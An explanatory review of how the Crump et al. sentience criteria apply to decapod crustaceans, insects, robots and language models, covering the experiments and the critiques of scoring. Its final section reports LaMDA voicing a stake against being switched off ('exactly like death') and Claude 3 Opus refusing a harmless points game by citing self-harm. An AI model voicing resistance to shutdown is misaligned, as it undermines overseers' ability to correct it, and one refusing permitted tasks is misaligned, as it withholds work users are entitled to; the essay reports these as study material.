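In *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, Barr and Elwood (2024) reported another test they had run in 2008. They injected crabs with morphine or water, then injected a hind leg with acetic acid or water. Morphine did not reduce the crabs' responses to the acid. It may be a poor painkiller for this species, in which case the result is weak evidence about whether the crabs were in pain.

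Given these conflicts, the very high rating for true crabs seems generous. Crump and colleagues acknowledge that opioids may only make crabs less responsive, and that evidence on how other drugs affect their responses to threats is limited. That evidence includes a study in which the antidepressant fluoxetine removed striped shore crabs' preference for the dark. A high rating would fit better and would not change the count.

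Research on painkillers in crustaceans is scarce. The review *Methods to Induce Analgesia and Anesthesia in Crustaceans* includes 87 entries on analgesia and 1,867 on anaesthesia. Morphine was the only opioid in the review.

Kasiouras, Rotllant and colleagues (2026) tested two other drugs on Norway lobsters in *Effects of analgesia on the response to a noxious stimulus*. They gave the lobsters a ten-second electric shock. All the untreated lobsters flipped their tails, typically about ten times. Only 7 of 13 flipped their tails after bathing in lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and 3 of 13 after an injection of aspirin. The drugs did not reduce the lobsters' general activity, so sedation is an unlikely explanation.

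The aspirin result is harder to interpret because no group received the injection without the drug. The aspirin solution contained alcohol, and the injected lobsters had higher lactate levels, so the injection itself may have stressed them. In addition, a tail flip is a rapid escape response that might not involve feeling. Astacids already had a very high rating on Criterion 4, so the experiment broadens the evidence but doesn't increase the number of criteria they meet.

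Nobody had tested whether injured decapods seek out painkillers. By the framework's definitions, Criterion 8 should therefore be rated "none" rather than "very low". Crayfish can learn to obtain amphetamines, so a similar experiment with painkillers looks feasible.

### Trade-offs

Appel and Elwood gave hermit crabs increasing electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs left shells of a preferred type at an average of 17.7 volts and shells of a less preferred type at 15.0 volts. The published p-value, which is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if shell type had no effect, was 0.0465, just below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Their test was one-tailed, so it counted only differences in the direction they had predicted. Crump and colleagues calculate that a two-tailed test, which counts differences in both directions, would have given 0.093, which most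 researchers would not call significant.

A second experiment used a constant 8 volts and did find that crabs were significantly less likely to leave the better shells. However, the two types of shell have different shapes and might conduct electricity differently. Magee and Elwood avoided this problem by varying the smell of the water. Crabs that smelled a predator were more likely to stay in their shells, even at 25 volts. But a strong smell of mussels, which are food, had the same effect. Among the crabs that left, the predator's smell did not change the voltage at which they left. Crump and colleagues settled on medium confidence.

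True crabs had only a low rating on this criterion. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, provide new evidence from another experiment they ran in 2008. They placed 60 shore crabs in a lit area next to a dark shelter, 20 times each. The light was dim or bright, and crabs that entered the shelter received no shock, a 6-volt shock or a 12-volt shock. Crabs entered less often when the shock was stronger and more often when the light was brighter.

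Barr and Elwood conclude that the crabs were balancing two things they wanted to avoid, shocks and bright light. This is plausible, but in dim light even crabs that received no shocks used the shelter less over time. Some of the difference in shelter use between bright and dim light may therefore be unrelated to accepting shocks. *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, a review of such experiments, rules out another explanation, that shocks make crustaceans avoid the dark, because animals shocked outside a shelter become more eager to enter a dark one.

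If future work justified high confidence in Criterion 5 alone, true crabs would have six high-confidence criteria and stay at "strong". High confidence in Criterion 3 as well would take them to seven, the threshold for "very strong". The recent experiments are relevant to both ratings but do not settle either.

### Protecting wounds and learning from shocks

The very high rating for self-protection in true crabs rests on five studies, none of which Crump and colleagues find fully convincing alone. In one, edible crabs touched their wounds more if researchers had pulled off a claw than if the crabs had shed it themselves. In another, crabs injected with formalin in one claw rubbed that claw and avoided walking on it. Barr and Elwood also found that 25 of the 72 crabs injected with acid rubbed the injected leg, while none of the 24 injected with water did.

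The evidence for hermit crabs is weaker. In one study, 31 of 61 crabs that had left their shells after a shock groomed their abdomens, but in two other studies only one crab did. This evidence received a high rating. Without that rating, anomurans would meet only two criteria and drop to "some evidence".

Caridean shrimps are one criterion short of "substantial". A 2008 study found that glass prawns groomed an antenna brushed with acid or caustic soda, and that a local anaesthetic reduced the grooming. Puri and Faulkes then saw no grooming in three other species, though they used a different acid. *The Effects of Caustic Soda and Benzocaine on Directed Grooming* has since reported similar results for glass prawns' eyestalks. The new result strengthens the case on Criterion 6, but it comes from the same species, so it does not explain why the other three did not groom.

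The most useful experiment on learning is a 1992 study of *Neohelice* by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues. Crabs received shocks in a light chamber. Each was paired with a "yoked" control crab that received the same shocks in a dark chamber. A day later, the crabs shocked in the light took longer to enter the light chamber than the controls did. Since both groups had received the same shocks, stress or general sensitivity could not explain the difference, and the crabs had learned where the shocks happened.

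Magee and Elwood (2016), in *No discrimination shock avoidance with sequential presentation of stimuli*, set shore crabs a harder task. They put each crab alternately on two sides of a partition, each with a shelter, and gave shocks in only one shelter. When the crabs could later choose freely, 36 went to the safe shelter and 30 to the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. During training, though, crabs left the shock shelter more often and sooner as the trials went on, which reduced the shocks they received.

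Crump and colleagues do not treat this as strong evidence that crabs cannot learn such things, because removing the partition may have confused the crabs, and bees also find it harder to learn about stimuli they meet one after the other. But the team considers this kind of learning the most likely to indicate sentience, so the failure matters more than failure on an easier task would.

A second correction in the Response makes the evidence slightly stronger. In a 1988 experiment, shore crabs learned to withdraw an eye when they felt a vibration that had previously come with a puff of air. The target article objected that the vibration might itself have been unpleasant. Two commentators, Abramson and Calvo, pointed out that the original experimenters had evidence that it was not.

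### Missing evidence and unstudied species

Four commentaries, including those by Comstock and by Mallatt and Feinberg, criticised the ratings for not distinguishing missing evidence from evidence that an animal fails a criterion. For penaeid shrimps, for example, the evidence on self-protection conflicted, with one report finding no grooming and another finding that shrimps groomed their injuries. There was no evidence on trade-offs or learning. All three criteria received the same "low" rating.

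Comstock proposed a plus for positive evidence, a minus for negative evidence and a zero for none. The Response proposed a two-sided scale, running from very high confidence that an animal fails a criterion, through very low confidence either way, to very high confidence that the animal satisfies it. Crump et al. had not needed the negative side because they had never found a case where the evidence leaned towards failure. They acknowledge that publication bias may be part of the reason, since negative results are harder to publish.

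The new scale makes the ratings clearer, but the grade still depends only on how many criteria an animal satisfies. An animal that convincingly satisfied three criteria and convincingly failed the other five would still have "substantial evidence" of sentience. Crump and colleagues would allow someone to override that grade by pointing to the failures, but it would be simpler if the rule took them into account from the start.

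Comstock estimates that researchers have looked for signs of pain in about 20 of the 15,000 decapod species. Crump and colleagues reject grading each species separately, because almost all would be graded "unknown or unlikely". They point out that most of the evidence for mammals comes from laboratory rats, and that nobody concludes from this that the sentience of other mammals is unknown.

Even the grade for true crabs combines evidence from several species. The best learning experiments used *Neohelice*, while the studies of wound care used shore crabs and edible crabs. Generalising among true crabs is reasonable, but extending the result to penaeids, which belong to the other suborder, is harder to justify. A mistake about penaeids would matter a great deal because farmers harvest more than 160 billion whiteleg shrimp, a penaeid species, in a year.

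### Weights and overlapping criteria

Culum Brown, who studies fish behaviour, suggested weighting the criteria so that weak ones would count for less. Jablonka and Ginsburg proposed a shorter scheme with four criteria, based on flexible learning, setting priorities and brain organisation.

Crump and colleagues do not object to weighting the criteria in principle, but they see difficulties. Researchers disagree about which criteria matter most. Some favour learning, while others favour flexible behaviour, the nervous system or the preference for painkillers. Even if everyone agreed that Criterion 8 was better evidence than Criterion 1, any numerical weight would be arbitrary, because nobody could say whether it was twice as good or ten times as good.

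Any choice of weights is difficult to justify, and a simple count does not avoid this problem, because it gives every criterion a weight of one. That is no less arbitrary than giving nociceptors half a point. However, equal weights are easy to understand and harder to adjust to get a preferred answer.

Irvine objects that Criterion 8 overlaps with Criteria 5 and 7, and more broadly that some criteria imply others. An animal that meets Criterion 3 must also meet Criteria 1 and 2. A convincing trade-off (Criterion 5) is indirect evidence for Criterion 3, and so for the first two. It also lends some support to the weaker versions of Criteria 4 and 8, so one good experiment could raise several ratings at once. According to Irvine, researchers should look for independent evidence in self-protection and learning.

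This has already happened to some extent in the decapod table. Crump and colleagues base their high confidence in nociceptors partly on behavioural evidence, so the same experiments count towards both Criterion 1 and the behavioural criteria. They are stricter with Criterion 3, where they keep confidence low even though crabs that learn from shocks presumably have some pathway carrying the information.

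Crump et al. accept that their criteria overlap but prefer a long and varied list, because it makes it more likely that someone has tested little-studied animals against at least some of the criteria. That is a good reason to collect many kinds of evidence. But Crump et al. object that Sneddon and colleagues' list counted some things twice, and the same objection applies to their own count.

### Confidence and degrees of sentience

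Veit (2022), in *Confidence Levels or Degrees of Sentience?*, suggests that the results could be read as evidence of how sentient an animal is, rather than how confident people can be that it is sentient, because sentience may have evolved gradually. On this reading, penaeid shrimps might have "quasi-sentience", and the law could protect animals according to their degree of sentience. Veit describes Crump et al. as having medium confidence in penaeid sentience, although their table puts penaeids in the lowest grade.

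The grades measure the strength of the evidence for sentience, not how sentient an animal is, though sentience may well come in degrees. Penaeid shrimps have a low count mainly because few people have studied them. If new experiments showed that they learn from shocks and tend their wounds, their grade would rise from "unknown or unlikely" to "substantial", even though their capacity to feel would not have changed.

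## Whether meeting the criteria shows that an animal or a machine can feel

Dawkins (2022), in *Unconscious humans, autonomous machines*, argued that many complex behaviours occur without sentience even in humans, so the framework leaves much doubt about whether crabs feel anything. Dawkins had already pointed out in a 2016 essay that humans often have several routes to the same action, some conscious and some not. A crab might avoid shocks by an unconscious route.

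Crump and colleagues reply that they know of no evidence that humans can unconsciously do what the more demanding behavioural criteria describe: weigh a risk of injury against a reward, tend a wound flexibly, learn in ways that go beyond classical conditioning, or value painkillers in sophisticated ways. If animals were like people in "unconscious mode", as Dawkins suggests, they should not have abilities that people have never shown in that mode.

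This is a good reply, but its strength depends on how hard researchers have looked for the human evidence. An experimenter can flash a picture too briefly for anyone to notice, but giving someone an injury that matters to them without their noticing is much harder and usually unethical. The lack of human evidence may partly reflect a lack of suitable experiments.

Fischer and colleagues discuss the "SPUD challenge", named after spinal cords cut off from the brain, plants and protozoa, unconscious humans, and decerebrate animals. Most researchers assume that none of these feel anything, so whatever they can do does not require feeling. Decerebrate cats, for example, can learn simple associations. Unconscious people meet the first three criteria, and also Criterion 4 because they respond to painkillers. Under the counting rule, four criteria would amount to "substantial evidence". This shows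 that an animal could meet all the neural criteria at a moment when it felt nothing. It is not a false result, because the rule is for grading kinds of animals, and humans are a kind that feels.

### One ability or a whole profile

The philosopher Patrick Butlin makes a different objection. He argues that the criteria pick out abilities that accompany sentience in humans, but that it isn't clear those abilities require sentience. A sceptic could therefore accept all the evidence and still reasonably suspend judgement. Key and Brown make a similar objection.

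Crump and colleagues accept that no single ability shows that an animal can feel, since an animal without feelings might have evolved another way to do the same thing. They think this becomes less likely the more of the abilities an animal has, so they want a long list drawn from several sciences.

How much stronger the evidence for feeling becomes when an animal meets several criteria depends on whether the abilities are independent. Suppose an animal without feelings had a one-in-two chance of showing each of four abilities. If each ability evolved separately, the chance of finding all four would be one in sixteen. If one unfeeling mechanism for making flexible decisions produced all four, the chance would still be about one in two. The criteria overlap, so the real figure is probably between these two, but nobody knows where.

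Another commentator, Ng, would set aside explanations that don't involve consciousness if they are conceivable but very unlikely. Crump and colleagues liked the emphasis on probability, but would not claim that the chance of meeting any single criterion without consciousness is low enough to ignore. They claim only that the criteria together can raise or lower the probability of sentience.

This also bears on Dawkins's complaint about wording. The confidence levels concern the criteria, while the grades concern sentience. Someone could be certain that crabs learn from shocks and still doubt that the shocks hurt. Crump and colleagues do not claim certainty, but they think it is fair to call the case "very strong" once an animal meets seven criteria. How well that label is justified depends on the argument that evidence for sentience accumulates as more criteria are met.

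### Comparing felt and unfelt stimuli

Butlin proposes to address this problem by comparing felt and unfelt processing in the same animal. Trace conditioning is a natural place to start because it seems to require awareness in people.

An experimenter would first show that an animal such as a bee can learn that a light predicts something unpleasant, which comes a moment after the light goes off. The experimenter would then repeat the training while distracting the bee or masking the light, for example by following it immediately with another stimulus. In people, such methods can keep a stimulus out of awareness while the brain still processes it. If the bee needs awareness for this kind of learning, it should no longer learn the link.

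Testing simple classical conditioning as a control would make the result more convincing. Humans can probably acquire it unconsciously, so a bee that still learned a simple association under masking would show that it was detecting the light. If the bee lost only the harder kind of learning, it would then match the human pattern. A sceptic would find this difficult to dismiss, because it tests whether awareness affects the animal's behaviour.

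A positive result would not be conclusive, because distraction might disrupt difficult tasks in any system with limited attention, whether or not it feels. The method also works better with lights and smells than with injuries, so a positive result might show that an animal sees consciously without showing that it feels pain.

Crump and colleagues note that by 2022 researchers had begun to look for this contrast in invertebrates, but they left it out of their framework, which was meant for assessing existing evidence. Leaving it out does not answer Butlin's point that a sceptic may suspend judgement for now, though policy-makers who accept the case for precaution do not need to convince the sceptic.

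### Roundworms, sponges and bacteria

The roundworm *C. elegans* is a good test of the scoring. By Irvine's count it meets three criteria: nociception, analgesia and Criterion 7. (Irvine's commentary calls the last "analgesia preference", but the number and the discussion fit associative learning.) Under the framework, meeting three criteria counts as "substantial evidence of sentience". Irvine thinks the worm probably isn't sentient, because it fails many other criteria, including sensory integration, which Irvine considers central. The grade therefore needs a lot of interpretation before anyone can use it.

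Andrews (2022), in *Does the sentience framework imply all animals are sentient?*, proposes "all animals are sentient" as a working hypothesis. Andrews asks whether the evidence would raise confidence in sentience for every animal if researchers looked for many kinds of feeling and not only pain, and considers how this approach could do so for *C. elegans* and even for sponges, which have no nervous system.

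Crump and colleagues reply to Irvine that the grade is a default, and that anyone who departs from it should give a reason. Irvine gives the failed criteria as a reason, so in their view the framework has worked as intended. They reply to Andrews that researchers should stay open to sentience in unlikely animals, but that assuming it in advance would not be open-minded.

Neither reply includes a grade for the worm, and Crump and colleagues did not review the nematode evidence in full. Their amendment to Criterion 7 might settle part of the matter. If the worm can learn only simple associations, it would now meet two criteria and drop to "some evidence". Irvine and Andrews would still disagree, because they start from different views of how likely a worm is to feel anything. The framework lists findings that should raise or lower that probability, but it does not include a starting value.

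Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, sorts animals with less reliance on counting criteria. A system is a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to help in designing precautions. An "investigation priority" falls short of this, but further research might change its status, and human activity affects it in ways that could call for precautions. Crabs, lobsters and caridean shrimps are candidates, while nematodes and penaeid shrimps are investigation priorities. "Investigation priority" seems to describe nematodes better than "substantial evidence" does, though Birch's scheme leaves more to judgement.

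Reber and colleagues went further than Andrews, claiming that bacteria fit the criteria "very nicely" once references to nerves are removed. Crump and colleagues found very little evidence for this. The support cited for avoidance learning in single cells was a set of anecdotal observations from 1906 of an organism that is not a bacterium. The support for decision-making was a magazine article that playfully credited the gut bacterium *E. coli* with free will. Almost anything could meet the criteria if the standards of evidence were loose, so the framework's confidence levels limit what qualifies as much as the criteria do.

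### Insects, and a precedent from birds

The framework's largest extension so far is to insects. In 2022 Gibbons and colleagues, including Crump and Birch, used it to review more than 250 papers on six orders of insects. According to Fischer and colleagues, adults in two orders, one containing cockroaches and termites and the other flies and mosquitoes, met six criteria with high or very high confidence. Both met the four neural criteria and the learning criterion. The sixth was flexible self-protection for cockroaches and termites, and trade-offs for flies and mosquitoes.

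On this measure, the evidence for flies is slightly stronger than the evidence for true crabs, which meet five criteria. Pooling the evidence for all adult insects raises the count to seven, enough for "very strong evidence". A larger group can therefore receive a higher grade even if no insect in it meets seven criteria, since the evidence of trade-offs can come from flies and the evidence of wound care from cockroaches.

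In a 2025 paper, Fischer and colleagues use the history of birds to defend the five-criterion threshold for legal protection. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to all warm-blooded animals. Researchers then had evidence of integrative brain regions, responses to painkillers and avoidance learning in birds, mostly pigeons. Nobody had tested birds for trade-offs, flexible self-protection or a preference for painkillers. Fischer and colleagues judge that birds would have met three criteria. They argue that if it was right to protect birds on that evidence, it is hard to call a threshold of five too low.

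One objection is that birds were always more likely than insects to be sentient, so protecting them required less evidence. Fischer and colleagues answer that this was far less obvious in 1970, when behaviourism was influential in psychology and many people thought consciousness required a neocortex or language. But people approve of the 1970 decision partly because later research supported it, and a decision can turn out well even if there wasn't enough evidence for it at the time. The Act also left out birds used in research and farming, so protecting the rest cost relatively little, which makes it a weaker precedent for regulating an industry.

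The same paper suggests three refinements to reduce false positives. Evidence that an animal lacks a trait should count differently from a lack of research. Criteria could carry different numbers of points, and weak evidence could earn only some of them, say a quarter. Crump and colleagues had rejected numerical weights as arbitrary, but Fischer and colleagues think the exact numbers matter less than being able to vary them and see whether the recommendation changes, which is an advantage over a fixed count.

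The third refinement would use evolutionary relationships to decide how far a finding extends. Nobody has looked for nociceptors in fleas, but fleas are close relatives of flies, and every insect studied has genes for some of the ion channels involved in nociception, so fleas probably have nociceptors too. Other traits come and go quickly. In one subfamily of bees, living in colonies evolved three times and disappeared as many as twelve times, so a finding about one species is weak evidence about another. If abilities such as wound care also come and go quickly, a grade for a whole order could mislead.

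Fischer and colleagues expect that refining the framework might change which precautions are justified for insects, but not whether precautions are justified at all. They mention Shelley Adamo, who doubts that insects feel pain but still takes precautions in her own laboratory.

### Could a simple machine pass?

Dawkins also claims that simple machines could easily meet all eight criteria. Levin (2022), in *Generalizing frameworks for sentience beyond natural species*, is more hopeful about such frameworks and wants researchers to extend them to AI, robots and engineered organisms, because speech and similarity to human brains are poor guides to whether these unfamiliar beings can feel.

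Crump and colleagues told Levin that their criteria might be a useful starting point for artificial systems. But they warned that using the criteria beyond evolved biological systems may undermine the reasons for choosing them, so each criterion would need checking and perhaps replacing. They did not directly answer Dawkins's claim about machines. We can test that claim against the wording of the criteria by imagining a small robot with a few sensors and a learning program.

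| Criterion | What the robot would need | Obstacle in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Nociception | A sensor that fires only when heat or pressure could damage it | None |
| 2 Sensory integration | A processor that combines camera and temperature readings | Requires brain regions |
| 3 Integrated nociception | A wire from the damage sensor to the processor | Requires neural pathways |
| 4 Analgesia | A setting that turns down the damage signal | Requires chemicals that affect a nervous system |
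| 5 Trade-offs | A program that subtracts expected damage from expected reward | None |
| 6 Self-protection | A map of its own body, used to shield the damaged part | None |
| 7 Learning | A program that learns by trial and error which actions prevent damage | None |
| 8 Analgesia preference | The same program, and a place where the damage signal is turned down | Requires a painkiller or anaesthetic |

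Dawkins is right if the criteria are read as descriptions of functions, because the robot then meets them. Read literally, four of them exclude it. Criterion 5, which Irvine considers the clearest of the behavioural tests, is among the easiest for a machine to meet. It requires a common measure of value, and any program that stores penalties and rewards as numbers has one.

Crump and colleagues cannot easily rely on the literal wording of their criteria to exclude machines, because they rejected tests tied to opioids or to a vertebrate brain. Someone could reasonably ask why feeling has to depend on chemistry or nerve cells at all.

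A better answer is that the robot has these features because an engineer read the list and built them in, whereas crabs' wound care and learning evolved because they helped crabs survive. Similar behaviour evolved in mammals for the same reason, and feeling may have been part of how it worked in both. Sneddon, Wolfenden and colleagues had already made a similar point in defence of fish in *Ample evidence for fish sentience and pain*, arguing that AI can only mimic responses to harmful stimuli, based on human observations and programming.

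This answer defends the inference about crabs but does not show that it is correct. If the robot feels nothing, flexible decisions and learning from damage do not strictly require feeling, and evolution might have produced them without it. The answer also would not cover every machine, because Birch accepts that virtual creatures could become sentience candidates if they evolved the same pattern of behaviour without anyone building it in.

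### Systems trained on human text

The difficulty is more severe for language models. A system may reproduce signs of sentience because people treat those signs as evidence, without being sentient. Birch calls this the gaming problem and compares it to a problem with investment funds that screen out companies with large fossil-fuel reserves. When Birch was looking for such funds for a charity, some still had oil companies among their largest holdings because those companies had found ways to meet the criteria.

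A system can game the criteria without any intention to deceive. Engineers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient whose face shows pain when a trainee doctor presses too hard. The face is useful for training but is not evidence of whether the robot feels. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including descriptions of pain and discussions of what makes them believable. A 2023 essay by Andrews and Birch, on York University's YFile, applies this to LaMDA, a Google system that told the engineer Blake Lemoine that being switched off would be "exactly like death". Those words would be evidence of fear if a person said them, but a system built to continue text as a human would could be expected to produce them whether or not it felt fear.

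Andrews and Birch argue that crabs and octopuses are different because they have not learned from human writing, so when they show a long and varied list of signs, they cannot be copying it from us. For the same reason, Andrews and Birch make an exception for a machine that reproduces an animal's brain neuron by neuron. In 2014 researchers tried this with a nematode and connected the result to a Lego robot. If a successful copy of a larger brain showed the same signs that had persuaded people that the original animal could feel pain, Andrews and Birch would take seriously the possibility that the copy could too.

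Birch would discount a language model's behaviour and look for signs of sentience in its internal computations. One possible sign is a "global workspace", a system that makes selected information available to many processes at once. A leading theory identifies consciousness with such a system. In 2024, Birch considered language models an investigation priority, but thought nobody could yet examine their inner workings well enough to find such signs reliably.

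### An experiment with stipulated pain

Birch and researchers at Google tried to adapt the trade-off test to large language models (LLMs). Their paper, *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024), was inspired by animal experiments, including the work on hermit crabs. The researchers wanted a behavioural test that did not rely on asking a model how it feels.

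Researchers told nine language models to pick 1, 2 or 3 and to get as many points as possible, with the number picked being the points earned. In one version, they also told the models that choosing 3 would bring momentary pain, rated from 1 to 10 or described in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In another, they told them that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. They ran each prompt 50 times. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, every model chose 3 every time.

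Four models made at least one clear trade-off, giving up points once the pain or pleasure passed a certain level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for pain on both scales but never for pleasure. GPT-4o did so for pleasure on both scales and for pain only on the numerical one, and GPT-4o mini did so once. Only Command R+ did so in all four conditions, although it avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to collecting points when the pain was "excruciating". Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was.

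Some of these patterns probably come from training. Claude 3 Opus often refused to play when the pain was "extremely intense", saying it would not encourage self-harm even hypothetically. Keeling and colleagues suggest that training models to be harmless can hide any graded response they may have to pain, and that training them to be helpful makes them keep pursuing the user's goal of scoring points.

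"Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?" does not present its results as a test of sentience. A hermit crab in a trade-off experiment receives a shock and has to combine it with other information from its senses and its body. The language models received only a sentence about pain, so the experiment does not meet Criterion 5 as Crump and colleagues wrote it. The experiment avoids relying on self-reports, but the models could still be imitating human behavior described in their training data, which is known as the gaming problem. Human writing contains many examples of people giving things up to avoid severe pain and accepting mild pain for a reward.

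Keeling and colleagues conclude that some models may represent how strongly pain and pleasure motivate people. A model could use such a representation to predict human choices without being motivated itself, or the representation could drive the model's own decisions, though even then the model might feel nothing. Keeling and colleagues hope that studying the models' internal workings will help distinguish these possibilities, much as studies of the nervous system supplement behavioural evidence in animals.
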